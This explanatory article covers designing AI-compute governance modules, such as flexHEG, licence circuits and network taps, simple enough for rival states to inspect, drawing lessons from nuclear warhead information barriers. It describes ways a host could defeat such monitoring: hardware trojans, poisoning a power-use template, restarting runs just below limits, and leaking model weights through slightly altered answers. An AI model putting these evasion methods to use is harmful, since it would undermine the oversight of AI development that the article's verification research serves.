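# Designing AI governance hardware to be simple enough for rivals to verify

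## What is a governance module, and why would rivals need to inspect it?

A governance module is a small device, attached to AI chips or to a data center's network, that records, checks or limits how the owner uses the computing power, according to an agreed rule. Researchers have proposed such modules for agreements between states that do not trust each other. Both states also need to trust the module itself, so each has to verify what is inside it. One proposal is to make the module simple enough for both to inspect completely.

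Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation, say 10^26 arithmetic operations. From the outside, a data center running a forbidden training run looks much like one answering customers' questions. Each state could demand to read the code and logs in the other's data centers, but it would then have to open its own. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that this could speed up the transfer of technology between competitors. A neutral body could inspect everything and announce only whether each state had complied, but the major powers would struggle to find or create one that they all trusted. The paper proposes using hardware instead. A module beside each AI chip counts the operations, and the modules together issue a signed statement that a model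 stayed under the limit, without revealing the actual figure.

The host is the state whose AI hardware the module monitors, and the inspector is the state that wants evidence of the host's compliance. Under a mutual agreement, each state is the host at home and the inspector abroad. Many papers call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier". *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper that uses these terms, assumes the worst case on both sides. The host is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules in secret, and the inspector is a similar alliance trying to steal the host's training data, code and model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model).

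The inspector fears a hidden switch that makes the module stop counting when it receives a particular pattern of data, while it still issues clean reports. Such a module could count correctly in every test. The host fears a hidden channel that sends its secrets out of the building, or a hidden control that lets the inspector shut down its chips in a crisis. Dalrymple (2025), in the talk *flexHEG*, stated the requirement for both sides. The hardware's owner must be able to rely on it not to enable covert surveillance, whatever later updates it receives, and nobody may hold a secret means of switching it off. The governing authority must be able to rely on the agreed restrictions whatever the owner tries, even with covert help from a foreign government.

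These fears make it hard to agree on who should build the module. The inspector has reason to suspect a switch in a module the host built, and the host has reason to suspect a channel in one the inspector built. A neutral manufacturer does not solve the problem, since either state might have bribed or infiltrated it. Publishing the design helps, but Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a published design can still contain a weakness too subtle for reviewers to spot. They cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The two states are looking for a jointly trusted chip, meaning a single chip that both accept as free of hidden functions.

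### The flexHEG proposal

One of the fullest designs for a governance module is flexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", a concept conceived by Dalrymple. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware. Its examples of rules included a cap on the total computation in a training run, a cap on dataset size, and a licence that the owner must keep current to run computations of a certain size. Three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, followed in April 2025. The technical report, Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), divides the module into two main parts.

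The first is the Guarantee Processor, a small auxiliary processor that collects data about the AI chip's work and checks it against the rule. The data might be the contents of the chip's memory, the instructions it receives, its traffic with other chips or its power consumption. When the check succeeds, the processor signs a certificate with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the certificate came from that device. Because a large training run is spread over many chips, the processors also exchange authenticated messages to establish a claim about the whole run. Depending on the agreement, they may only report or also block work that breaks a rule.

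The Guarantee Processor's position affects how far anyone can trust its measurements. If it is plugged in at the side of the machine, it reads what other components pass to it, and a host might falsify those readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer an "Interlock", a component on the path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip. An Interlock can work without relying on the chip's internals, so the two states have less need to understand or trust them.

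The second part is the Secure Enclosure, a sealed housing around the AI chip and the Guarantee Processor. Without it, a host could open the machine and rewire the module or extract the signing key. Some versions only leave evidence of an intrusion, while others disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne intend the enclosure to function separately from the processor, and different parties might design and make the two. Even if the processor has no hidden functions, trusting the system also requires a working enclosure, secure custody from the factory to the data center, and some protection for the host's secrets in any information that leaves the building.

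AI chips already contain several processors, but Petrie and Aarne argue that a dedicated one is much easier to audit. It can be smaller and simpler, speed matters less, and its makers can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also counts the much lower performance requirement as an advantage of a separate processor, and finds little precedent for a fast one trusted by both rivals.

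A governance device could still be much simpler than FlexHEG, whose processor has to run general-purpose software because the rules are supposed to change. Petrie and Aarne would also like it to be able to recheck a sample of the AI chip's calculations, which would take roughly 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The simplest option is fixed-function logic, circuitry that does one set task and runs no software. Such a circuit could compute hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change, so a host that hands over the hash today commits itself to the data without showing them. The circuit might sit in a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable to record or hash it. An inspector would have much less to examine, but the tap could not determine whether a training run was legal.

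### From design code to packaged chip

How a chip is made determines what there is to inspect. Working from a specification, engineers describe the circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog. This code looks like a computer program, but it states which signals exist and how they change with each tick of the chip's clock. A synthesis program translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates (tiny circuits for operations such as AND and NOT) and the connections between them. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) places an equivalence check after this step, in which software compares the netlist with the code to catch unintended changes. Other programs then assign each gate a position and route the wires to produce the layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire in every layer of the chip.

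Most design companies own no advanced factory. They send the layout file to an outside manufacturer, or foundry, and depend on it to build exactly what the file shows, as *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes. The foundry makes a set of masks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer. A machine projects light through a mask, shrinks the image and focuses it on a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The light's wavelength ranges from 365 nanometres for less complex designs to 13.5 for some of the finest details, according to ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. The foundry builds up the circuit layer by layer and cuts the wafer into chips. Each chip then goes into a protective package, which has external pins and hides the circuit from view.

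The chip industry calls each generation of its manufacturing process a node and labels it with a length in nanometres, which is smaller for newer generations. A trailing node is an older process with larger features than the leading edge. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip whose circuit can't be changed after manufacture. An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip made as a grid of repeated logic blocks, and the buyer sets its circuit later by loading a configuration file. Petrie and Aarne list FPGAs among their options for the Guarantee Processor, partly because such a uniform structure might be easier to check.

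A hardware trojan is a deliberate hidden change to a chip's design or manufacture that alters its behaviour. Dorschel and colleagues stress that, unlike a software flaw, it stays in the finished chip for life because no update can remove it. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, lists three things an attacker might want a trojan to do: make the chip unusable, transmit sensitive information from it, or let it receive signals that make it operate abnormally. In a governance module, the host would fear the first two, a shutdown control and a leak, while the inspector would fear the third, a hidden switch.

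The NIST paper finds that someone could insert a trojan into the chip at three stages: the original design, the integration of blocks bought from other companies, and manufacturing. It rates designers as the most dangerous because they know the circuit and can choose a trigger input so rare that ordinary testing never sets it off. A manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where it is easier to detect. On a scale from 0 to 10, the threat is 10 if the parties at all three stages collude, 8 if all but the manufacturer do, and 6 if all but the designer do. These scores are a ranking, not a measurement of risk, but they show why rivals cannot inspect only the factory. They have to check the design for unwanted functions, and separately check that the silicon matches the design.

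Security engineers call the parts that need such checking the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For a flexHEG statement that a training run stayed under 10^26 operations, this would include the Guarantee Processor, the software on it, the store for its signing key, the enclosure, and the connection that carries the measurements. A flaw in any of these could result in a false statement with a valid signature.

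### The argument from simplicity

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available countermeasures for chips in general and finds that none gives enough protection by itself. It recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest assurance for the most critical chips. The case for a simple module rests on the hope that a device can be made small enough to avoid much of this difficulty.

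Aarne and Petrie outline how inspection might work. The states agree on a design, and a party other than the manufacturer tests every processor. Inspectors then draw a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, image some or all of them in great detail, and compare the images with the agreed design. If a production run contains 1,000 altered devices, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Sampling makes it practical to check large numbers of devices, but only if inspectors can recognise an altered chip when they examine one. Keeping the design simple is meant to ensure that they can.

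Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. **A useful function fits in a small circuit.** The module has to do something that matters to an agreement, such as hashing traffic or counting operations, with little enough logic that people can account for all of it. A device that is easy to inspect but tells the inspector nothing of value would be pointless.

2. **Inspectors can examine a small circuit on a coarse process completely.** On a trailing node the features are larger and, in a small design, fewer. The claim is that inspectors can image the whole chip and match every part of it to the agreed layout, with nothing left over that they cannot explain.

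3. **Both states can check its logic completely.** A perfect match between silicon and layout proves only that the factory followed its instructions. The states must also establish that the design does what the agreement requires and nothing else, including on the rare inputs that a malicious designer would choose as triggers.

4. **Complete checking helps defenders more than attackers.** The states that review the module are also the likeliest to attack it, as Aarne and Petrie observe, and they will know the design in every detail. Openness therefore has to remove more weaknesses than it reveals.

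5. **No easier route gives the same assurance.** Even a feasible jointly trusted chip would be a poor investment if states could get equal confidence from equipment that already exists.

Cankaya disputes the last premise. He recommends that researchers strongly de-prioritise general-purpose processors and AI chips meant for two rival states to trust, and says nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on jointly trusted electronics without getting beyond extremely minimal ASICs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a group of AI machines. The taps hash the traffic, and the inspector can later pick any of the hashes and require the host to submit the data behind it to a secure facility. In Cankaya's version, the facility is used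 for recomputation, which means running a declared AI workload again to check that it produces the recorded result. The host and inspector each do this on their own machine, and their results must match before any result leaves the facility. The only parts that both states have to inspect are analog parts without logic, such as the glass splitters that send the same light signal to each side.

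## What did nuclear inspectors learn from building simple electronics?

Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. If two states agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector needs evidence that a closed container holds a real warhead and not a dummy. The plutonium or uranium inside emits gamma rays, which a detector can measure from outside. But the gamma rays also reveal the kind, amount and arrangement of the material, which every nuclear state keeps secret. Past treaties between the United States and Russia avoided this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers and assuming an agreed number of warheads on each, according to Yan and Glaser in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*.

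An information barrier is a device that measures a warhead, analyses the data internally and displays only pass or fail. As with a governance module, the host (here the state that owns the warhead) fears a leak and the inspector fears a hidden switch. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) calls the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. The two can conflict, because an inspector may want to examine the device after the measurement, and the host will be reluctant to hand it over when it might still hold secret data. Kütt and Glaser found that no barrier had satisfied both sides at once in thirty years of research.

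In Princeton University's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, Glaser describes a visit by Russian inspectors to the United States in the early 2000s. The inspectors saw a green light on a detector, which was meant to confirm that some weapon components were real. One of them replied that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery.

Researchers have tried two kinds of test. An attribute test checks for agreed properties, such as the presence of more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. A template test compares an object's gamma rays with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might pick that warhead at random from deployed missiles. A template test can use a simpler detector and take minutes instead of hours, but someone has to store the recording, which is secret.

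### Prototypes from CIVET to IBX

Most of the projects named simplicity as a way to build confidence. The table shows the projects' processors and operating systems as listed by Kütt and Glaser, whose own device comes last.

| System | Developer | Processor | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory, from 1988 | Intel 186 and an FPGA | Custom software only |
| AMS/IB | US laboratories, shown in 2000 | Intel 386SX and 486DX | ROM-DOS, Windows |
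| TRIS | Sandia National Laboratories, 1999–2001 | 586-class | ROM-DOS |
| NG-AMS | US laboratories, 2005–2008 | x86 for data, 8-bit 8051 for the barrier | Windows XP, custom software |
| NG-TRIS | Sandia, from 2007 | AMD 586 and an FPGA | ROM-DOS |
| UK-Norway Initiative | Britain and Norway, from 2007 | 8-bit ATmega2560 | Custom software only |
| IBX | Princeton University, 2015 | Zynq-7010 (ARM processor and FPGA) | Linux |
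| IBX II | Princeton University, 2019 | MOS 6502 | Apple IIe built-in software |

CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) had no general-purpose operating system, but it relied on commercial hardware to turn the detector's signal into numbers. Such hardware typically contains other small processors that run the manufacturer's private code. AMS/IB needed five computers to check six attributes of plutonium. Four collected data from the detectors and the fifth combined the results.

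The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on information barriers in the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002). Kütt and Glaser describe AMS/IB as American work in support of the initiative. Russian scientists built a separate system, AVNG, with help from two American laboratories. AVNG tested for the presence of plutonium, a plutonium mass above 2 kilograms, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. It was unfinished when the initiative ended, and its builders demonstrated it to a joint audience at Sarov, Russia, in 2009. Yan and Glaser report that it had a secure mode and an open mode. An inspector would need a way to confirm that the hardware behaves the same in both.

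NG-AMS had a very simple barrier, an 8-bit microcontroller with custom software, but the computer that collected the data ran Windows XP. Its designers made it harder to plant an altered part by buying ordinary commercial parts "blind" and choosing among them at random, but this didn't make Windows XP any easier to inspect. TRIS, the best-known template system, kept two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure, one for secret data and one for the output. Early versions had a commercial signal analyser outside the enclosure, and later ones replaced it with an FPGA inside.

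The British and Norwegian team came closer to a simple design. It used an 8-bit chip without an operating system and published the schematics and source code. However, the chip was a modern commercial product, and a circuit board schematic does not show what is inside the board's chips. Glaser complained to Princeton University that people keep adding features to such devices until "no one really understands" them completely.

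The first Princeton device, IBX, shows how easily this happens even to people trying to avoid it. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, by Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, describes an information barrier costing about $700, built around a hobbyist board called the Red Pitaya. A fast converter and an FPGA replaced most of the usual electronics between the detector and the computer, so there were few separate components. But the board had a dual-core processor and 512 megabytes of memory, and it ran Linux, with most of the analysis in Python scripts. The designs of the processor and the board were also proprietary, so the paper called the board an interim solution. It suggested moving all the functions onto the FPGA and dropping the processor, though an FPGA has its own trust problems.

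By then, almost every nuclear state had experience designing barriers. China's Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry, where Yan worked, completed one similar to AMS/IB in 2011. Yan and Glaser found no common framework or standards across these designs.

### IBX II, a barrier built from an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser built their second device, IBX II, from an Apple IIe home computer of the early 1980s, two added circuit cards and a standard radiation detector. The computer's processor, the MOS 6502, runs at 1 megahertz and has 4,237 transistors. Processors of the early 1990s already had millions. The barrier's software takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory to run.

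A gamma ray hitting the detector's crystal causes a flash of light, which the detector turns into a voltage pulse. The height of the pulse depends on the energy of the gamma ray. One card converts the height into a number from 0 to 255, and the processor adds one to the count for that number. The other card supplies the detector with high voltage. At about 2,000 pulses a second, a typical rate for a detector one metre from the object, the device collects its full 262,144 counts in two to three minutes.

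The software then has to correct the energy scale, because a detector's response can drift. Pieces of welding rod containing thorium surround the crystal and emit gamma rays of a known energy. The software finds their peak and stretches or shrinks the whole spectrum until the peak is in the right place. It merges the 256 channels into twelve broad energy bins and compares these with the template by a chi-squared test, a standard measure of how far a set of counts departs from the expected counts:

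χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the measured count in bin i and Tᵢ is the template's count. Dividing by Tᵢ allows for the larger chance variation in a bin with more counts. The example below uses made-up figures and only four bins.

| Bin | Template | Genuine item | Contribution to χ² | Altered item | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,200 | 0.40 | 98,000 | 40.0 |
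| 2 | 80,000 | 79,850 | 0.28 | 83,600 | 162.0 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 49,900 | 0.20 | 49,000 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 32,144 | 32,194 | 0.08 | 31,544 | 11.2 |
| Total | 262,144 | 262,144 | 0.96 | 262,144 | 233.2 |

The altered item has some extra material that emits gamma rays in the second bin. Since the device always stops at the same total, the other bins lose counts. Only about 1.4 percent of the counts have moved, but the score rises from about 1 to 233. Chance alone adds about 1 per bin on average, so a genuine item should score around 12 across the twelve bins. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set the pass mark at 100. In a real treaty, the two sides would have to negotiate it, because genuine warheads of the same type differ slightly in age and manufacture.

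The researchers tested the device on small laboratory sources. The valid item was cobalt-60, and the invalid item was the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source nearby. They measured each 150 times, and the scores fell into two clearly separate groups. In a comparison using another pair of sources, the device produced a spectrum essentially as good as that from a modern commercial detector system. The experiment gives good evidence that a 1970s processor can do the calculation. It gives less evidence about how well the device resists cheating, because nobody had designed the invalid item to imitate the valid one, and no hostile team had tried to alter the device.

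### Two reasons to trust an old chip

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons why such hardware should be easier to trust. First, a processor thousands or millions of times less powerful than a modern one has little room for a hidden function. Second, the 6502 is unusually well documented. Its original design files are not available, but hobbyists photographed the chip at high resolution and worked out the complete circuit from the pictures. Others used that circuit to build a working replica from individual transistors.

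Low capability makes a hidden function harder to include, but it does not rule one out. *Vintage Verification* (Glaser and Kutt, 2018) describes a demonstration mode in which the computer shows the radiation spectrum on its screen, and the 2019 version can save complete spectra to a floppy disk for testing. These features are legitimate in a prototype, but a host would fear exactly this kind of disclosure, since software running on a 6502 can leak everything the device measures. The program is only 4,000 bytes, short enough for the host to read in full and confirm that no such routine remains. Glaser told Princeton University that a backdoor in such a simple chip would be basically impossible, but even if he is right, someone still has to check the program.

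The other reason is that a chip from the early 1980s was made decades before anyone had specified this kind of barrier. Kütt and Glaser find it implausible that its makers, by accident or on purpose, put in a weakness that would defeat a device nobody had yet designed and that escaped notice for forty years. This is a strong argument against a targeted hardware trojan, since the attacker would have had to know what to target. It applies only to the old parts, though. Kütt and Glaser had the two added cards made for the project, and one of them handles every measurement before it reaches the processor.

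A governance module would mostly lose this second advantage. A chip manufactured today on a trailing node may be as simple as a 6502, but its designers and its factory could know that it will monitor AI hardware. Its low capability would be the only remaining reason to trust it. This difference is easy to overlook because the Western Design Center still makes the 6502, so a chip of that type could date from 1983 or from last year.

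Each side would need to confirm that an old-looking chip package contains an old circuit, because a state could put a new chip inside that has the same pins and normally behaves the same way. Buying a used computer on the open market helps only until one side is alone with it and could swap the chip. Kütt and Glaser left this problem for future work and suggested two approaches. Inspectors could compare the chip with the known 6502 circuit using high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or they could find a way to confirm its age or origin directly. If microscopy could account for every transistor, the chip's age would hardly matter. Age is most useful as an argument when inspection is incomplete, but it then depends on evidence of where the chip has been for forty years.

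Random selection could reduce the risk. The inspector supplies n copies of the instrument, the host takes apart all but two chosen at random, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. If exactly two copies are altered, the chance that both remain is 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten copies. If only one is altered, the chance that it remains is 2/n, or 20 percent for ten copies, although its readings might then differ from those of the other copy. As with the sampling of governance modules, the host must be able to recognise an altered copy when taking it apart.

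### Simpler devices and official use since 2019

Glaser presented IBX II as a benchmark and challenged others to build something simpler or defeat it. His group then turned to the secret template. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) points out that TRIS identifies weapon components from only 16 numbers, and reports experiments in which template matching revealed no classified information. Reducing the data this way simplifies the electronics and leaves less information to leak.

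The clearest attempt at simpler electronics is the circuit in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026). It uses no software or programmable chips. It has about 500 parts, such as resistors, capacitors and individual transistors, mostly around a centimetre in size. Inspectors can X-ray each part, test it on a bench or cut it open.

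The device sends pulses of neutrons through the object and counts those that come out the other side. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival time gives the energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons that would arrive 56 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counts arrivals between 54 and 58 microseconds, and then between 95 and 105 microseconds, where the uranium does not absorb strongly. The inspector sees only these two totals, as binary numbers on a row of LEDs. The ratio of the first count rate to the second was about 0.37 for highly enriched uranium and 0.48 for a dummy of depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. The full, sensitive detector signal passes through only 15 of the parts, so the host can concentrate its checks there.

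Kowitt and colleagues argue that the Apple IIe approach eases the problem without removing it, because the two sides still have to authenticate a programmable processor and its stored software. Their own device is less flexible, since a different measurement requires physical changes to the circuit. A supplier could also substitute a malicious part, and the team has not yet defined how to check where parts come from or how many to destroy in testing. The team also has not dealt with the detector, the cables or the high-voltage supply. Even with 500 visible components, the two sides would have to negotiate procedures for the supply chain.

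No state has relied on any of these barriers under a treaty. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, never required such confirmation before it expired in February 2026.

The long record of failure shows that complex barriers are very hard to authenticate. It is much weaker evidence about something as small as IBX II, which no pair of rival governments has publicly tried to certify and authenticate together. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* supports its case against a jointly trusted chip with a review, not named in the text, that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". But a method becomes accepted when two states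 agree to accept it, and the states never had to decide because no treaty called for a barrier. Kütt and Glaser think, though, that distrust of the electronics is part of the reason no treaty did.

### What carries over to AI monitoring

Researchers have begun to apply the template method to AI chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current about 200,000 times a second. Kimpson trained a statistical model on the current recorded while the chip was idle or answering queries, and the model flagged any other pattern. It caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within a few seconds. The inspector needs no examples of forbidden work and no access to the chip's internals.

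The reliability of a template from a host's own chip depends on the conditions under which the inspector recorded it. Inspectors face the same difficulty in finding a genuine reference warhead. Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, which totaled about 28 minutes. The monitor then missed every part of one run in which training shared the chip with permitted work, and it raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspector. A test with undisguised training would not have exposed the fault, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of such training. A simpler processor would not prevent this kind of cheating, because it would correctly compare the data with a bad template.

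Speed is a larger obstacle to copying the nuclear designs. A warhead measurement lasts a few minutes, and IBX II takes in about 2,000 one-byte readings a second, or 16 kilobits. Kimpson's probe produces about 3 megabits a second for a single chip. Cankaya estimates that a data center with 100,000 AI chips serving customers at full capacity would need an outside connection of about 400 gigabits a second. That is 50,000 bytes for each tick of the Apple IIe's clock.

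## What can a small module do, and what is beyond it?

The Apple IIe's processor is far too slow to read a connection like that, but some agreements wouldn't need a module that can. One module might only measure how long an AI chip runs. Another might recheck the chip's arithmetic, which could take a circuit several hundred thousand times larger. So the first premise of the argument from simplicity, that a useful function fits in a small circuit, is true of only some functions.

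Designers report circuit sizes in different units. Those who work with FPGAs count look-up tables, the small memories that an FPGA uses as logic gates. *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (2022) converts FPGA circuit sizes to transistor counts, using 36 transistors per look-up table, 24 per flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit) and 6 per bit of on-chip memory. Several of the sizes below rely on that conversion and could be wrong by a factor of two or three. For comparison, the Apple IIe's 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors.

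| Function | Input and output | Data rate | What the result shows about AI use | Transistors | Is fixed-function logic enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and timekeeping | Clock ticks in, a total out | A few bytes per report | How long the chip ran, and so the most it could have computed | About 4,000 | Yes |
| Logging power use | Current readings in, a timed record out | About 3 Mb/s per chip | When the chip was busy, and roughly how busy | Thousands, plus a converter and storage | Yes, for recording |
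| Checking a signed licence | A licence in, permission to run out | Under 1 kilobyte per licence | That the licensing authority approved this amount of use | About 40,000 | Yes, or a tiny processor with a fixed program |
| Hashing network traffic | Packets in, hashes out | 100 to 800 Gb/s per link | Nothing by itself, but the host can no longer change its account of the data | 0.6 to 5 million, plus packet handling | Yes |
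| Encrypting a full-speed link | Readable data in, encrypted data out | 800 to 1,600 Gb/s per link | Which chips could exchange data | Probably millions | For the cipher, but hardly for managing keys |
| Recomputing part of a workload | Inputs and results in, match or mismatch out | Depends on the size of the sample | That declared operations gave the recorded results | About 1 billion in flexHEG | Only if the operations never change |
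| Judging what a workload is for | Measurements, logs or code in, a verdict out | From 10 kilobytes a second per chip | Whether the workload probably breaks a rule | Up to a whole AI chip | No |

### Counting, licensing and power logging

A 64-bit counter that adds one at each tick of a clock would take almost 300 years to fill up, even at 2 gigahertz. An inspector can use it to find out how long a chip has been running, and from that calculate the most it could have computed. If each AI chip performs at most 10^15 operations a second, ten thousand of them would have to run at full speed for about 116 days to reach the 10^26 operations in the example agreement. If the counters show less running time than that, the host has stayed under the limit, whatever software it used. A longer running time doesn't show whether the host broke the limit, because 116 days of answering customers' questions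 would give the same reading.

Counting operations would be more informative, but the count has to come from inside the AI chip. Nvidia's H100 already counts floating-point operations and memory accesses. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers such counters the weakest option against an adversary, because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) instead proposes counting clock cycles, which every AI chip can track. Comparing several clocks on the chip might reveal tampering.

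The example agreement, though, limits the total computation used to make each model, so the modules must combine counts from many chips without counting any operation twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The correct total is 3,000, but if each module kept only a running total, A's module would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each module therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that could have influenced the data, and sends the list with the data. A list for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes. Storing it in on-chip memory would take roughly 1.4 billion transistors, so a designer would probably add a separate memory chip, which inspectors would also have to examine.

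A host could also stop a training run just below the limit, save the half-trained model and load it as the "data" for a new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the module accept outside data only if an auditor has checked it or it is a few months old. With a three-month delay at each restart, a host would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations in steps of 10^26.

A module that enforces a limit as well as reporting on it needs a way to receive permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a circuit that starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random number. A licensing authority signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. A valid licence raises the allowance, each operation lowers it by one, and at zero the circuit blocks the AI chip. The host can't reuse an old licence because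 the random number changes every time. It also can't extract a secret by taking the circuit apart, because the key inside is public.

Petrie estimates that this takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for the signature check. The estimate relies on a 9,000-gate design by Wenger and Hutter, which is a tiny processor rather than pure fixed-function logic, so the two states would have to check its program as well as its circuit. They would also have to trust the random number generator, and Petrie concedes that such generators are difficult to verify. A counter in write-once memory would avoid this problem, and about 2,000 bits would be enough for five years of daily licences.

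Petrie's main concern is a well-funded private group that obtains chips illegally. Between rival states, the same circuit is the kind of shutdown control the host fears. If every licence needs both states' signatures, either state can stop the other's chips by refusing to sign, but if the host can sign alone, the circuit doesn't limit the host at all.

Logging power use raises no such dispute, because the module only records. At the rate Kimpson's probe takes readings, one chip produces about 32 gigabytes of data a day. Ansari rates power metering as ready to use for detecting heavy computing, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, for example. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower use in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors would estimate total computing from the readings, then check that the host's declared workloads add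 up to that amount.

### Hashing a fast link

SHA3-256, a standard hash function, takes in a message 1,088 bits at a time. After each block it scrambles its internal state in 24 nearly identical rounds before it accepts the next one. A straightforward circuit completes one round per clock cycle. At 200 MHz, a modest speed for an old process, it can take in

1,088 bits ÷ 24 cycles × 200 million cycles per second ≈ 9.07 Gb/s.

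A 100 Gb/s link, which Cankaya and colleagues describe as typical at the edge of a data center, therefore needs 12 such circuits. The circuits can't split one message between them, because hashing each block requires the result from the previous block. The module has to distribute separate groups of packets among the circuits by a fixed scheme, so that the host can reproduce the same hashes later. A 1 MHz processor that took in one byte per cycle would handle 8 Mb/s, which is 1/12,500 of the link's rate. A real 8-bit processor at that clock speed would be much slower, since it needs many cycles for each byte.

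Published hardware is faster than this simple circuit. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* cites a SHA-3 core that hashes about 34 Gb/s and occupies about 5,500 look-up tables on an older FPGA. The core probably completes more than one round per cycle, since at one round per cycle it would have to run at 750 MHz.

| Link speed | Simple circuits needed (9.07 Gb/s each) | Published cores needed (34 Gb/s each) |
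|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 2 | 1 |
| 100 Gb/s | 12 | 3 |
| 400 Gb/s | 45 | 12 |
| 800 Gb/s | 89 | 24 |

Twelve of the published cores would fill about 13 percent of a mid-range FPGA that costs around $4,000. By the conversion above, each core is equivalent to about 200,000 transistors, or nearly fifty 6502s. A twelve-core design is no longer tiny, but inspectors would only have to understand one core and then confirm that the others are copies.

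Network equipment wraps data in headers, which contain addresses, sequence numbers and other delivery information. Data centers rarely keep the headers, so a host could not reproduce a hash that covered them. The tap therefore also needs logic to find where each header ends, which Cankaya expects to take another 5 to 10 percent of the FPGA at 400 Gb/s.

A host could also hide messages in packet headers or timing. Cankaya and colleagues want their device to overwrite the free header fields and release packets on a fixed schedule, so it would have to store packets until their release. Ten milliseconds of traffic at 100 Gb/s is a billion bits. At 6 transistors per bit, storing it on the chip would take 6 billion transistors, thousands of times more than the hashing needs. A memory chip is very regular, so it may be easier to inspect than its size suggests, but it would still be part of the trusted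 computing base.

An inspector can't tell from the hashes alone whether the traffic came from training, customer questions or software updates. The hashes become evidence when the host has to produce the data behind them and show which declared workload it came from. Even then, a host might hide a secret model in ordinary answers by slightly changing the wording. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) could go undetected even after recomputation. For 200,000 chips at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. A better hash circuit would not help, because it would correctly hash the altered answers. To prevent such leaks, the researchers favour making recomputation exact.

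### Turning light into bits

The hash circuits can start only once the traffic has been converted to ones and zeros. On a slower optical link, a bright pulse stands for one and a dim pulse for zero, and a simple circuit can compare the brightness with a threshold. The fastest links use four brightness levels, so each pulse carries two bits, and may send more than 100 billion pulses a second. The levels are close together and each pulse smears into the next, so the receiver has to measure the signal, work out how the link distorted it and correct the distortion before it can read any bits.

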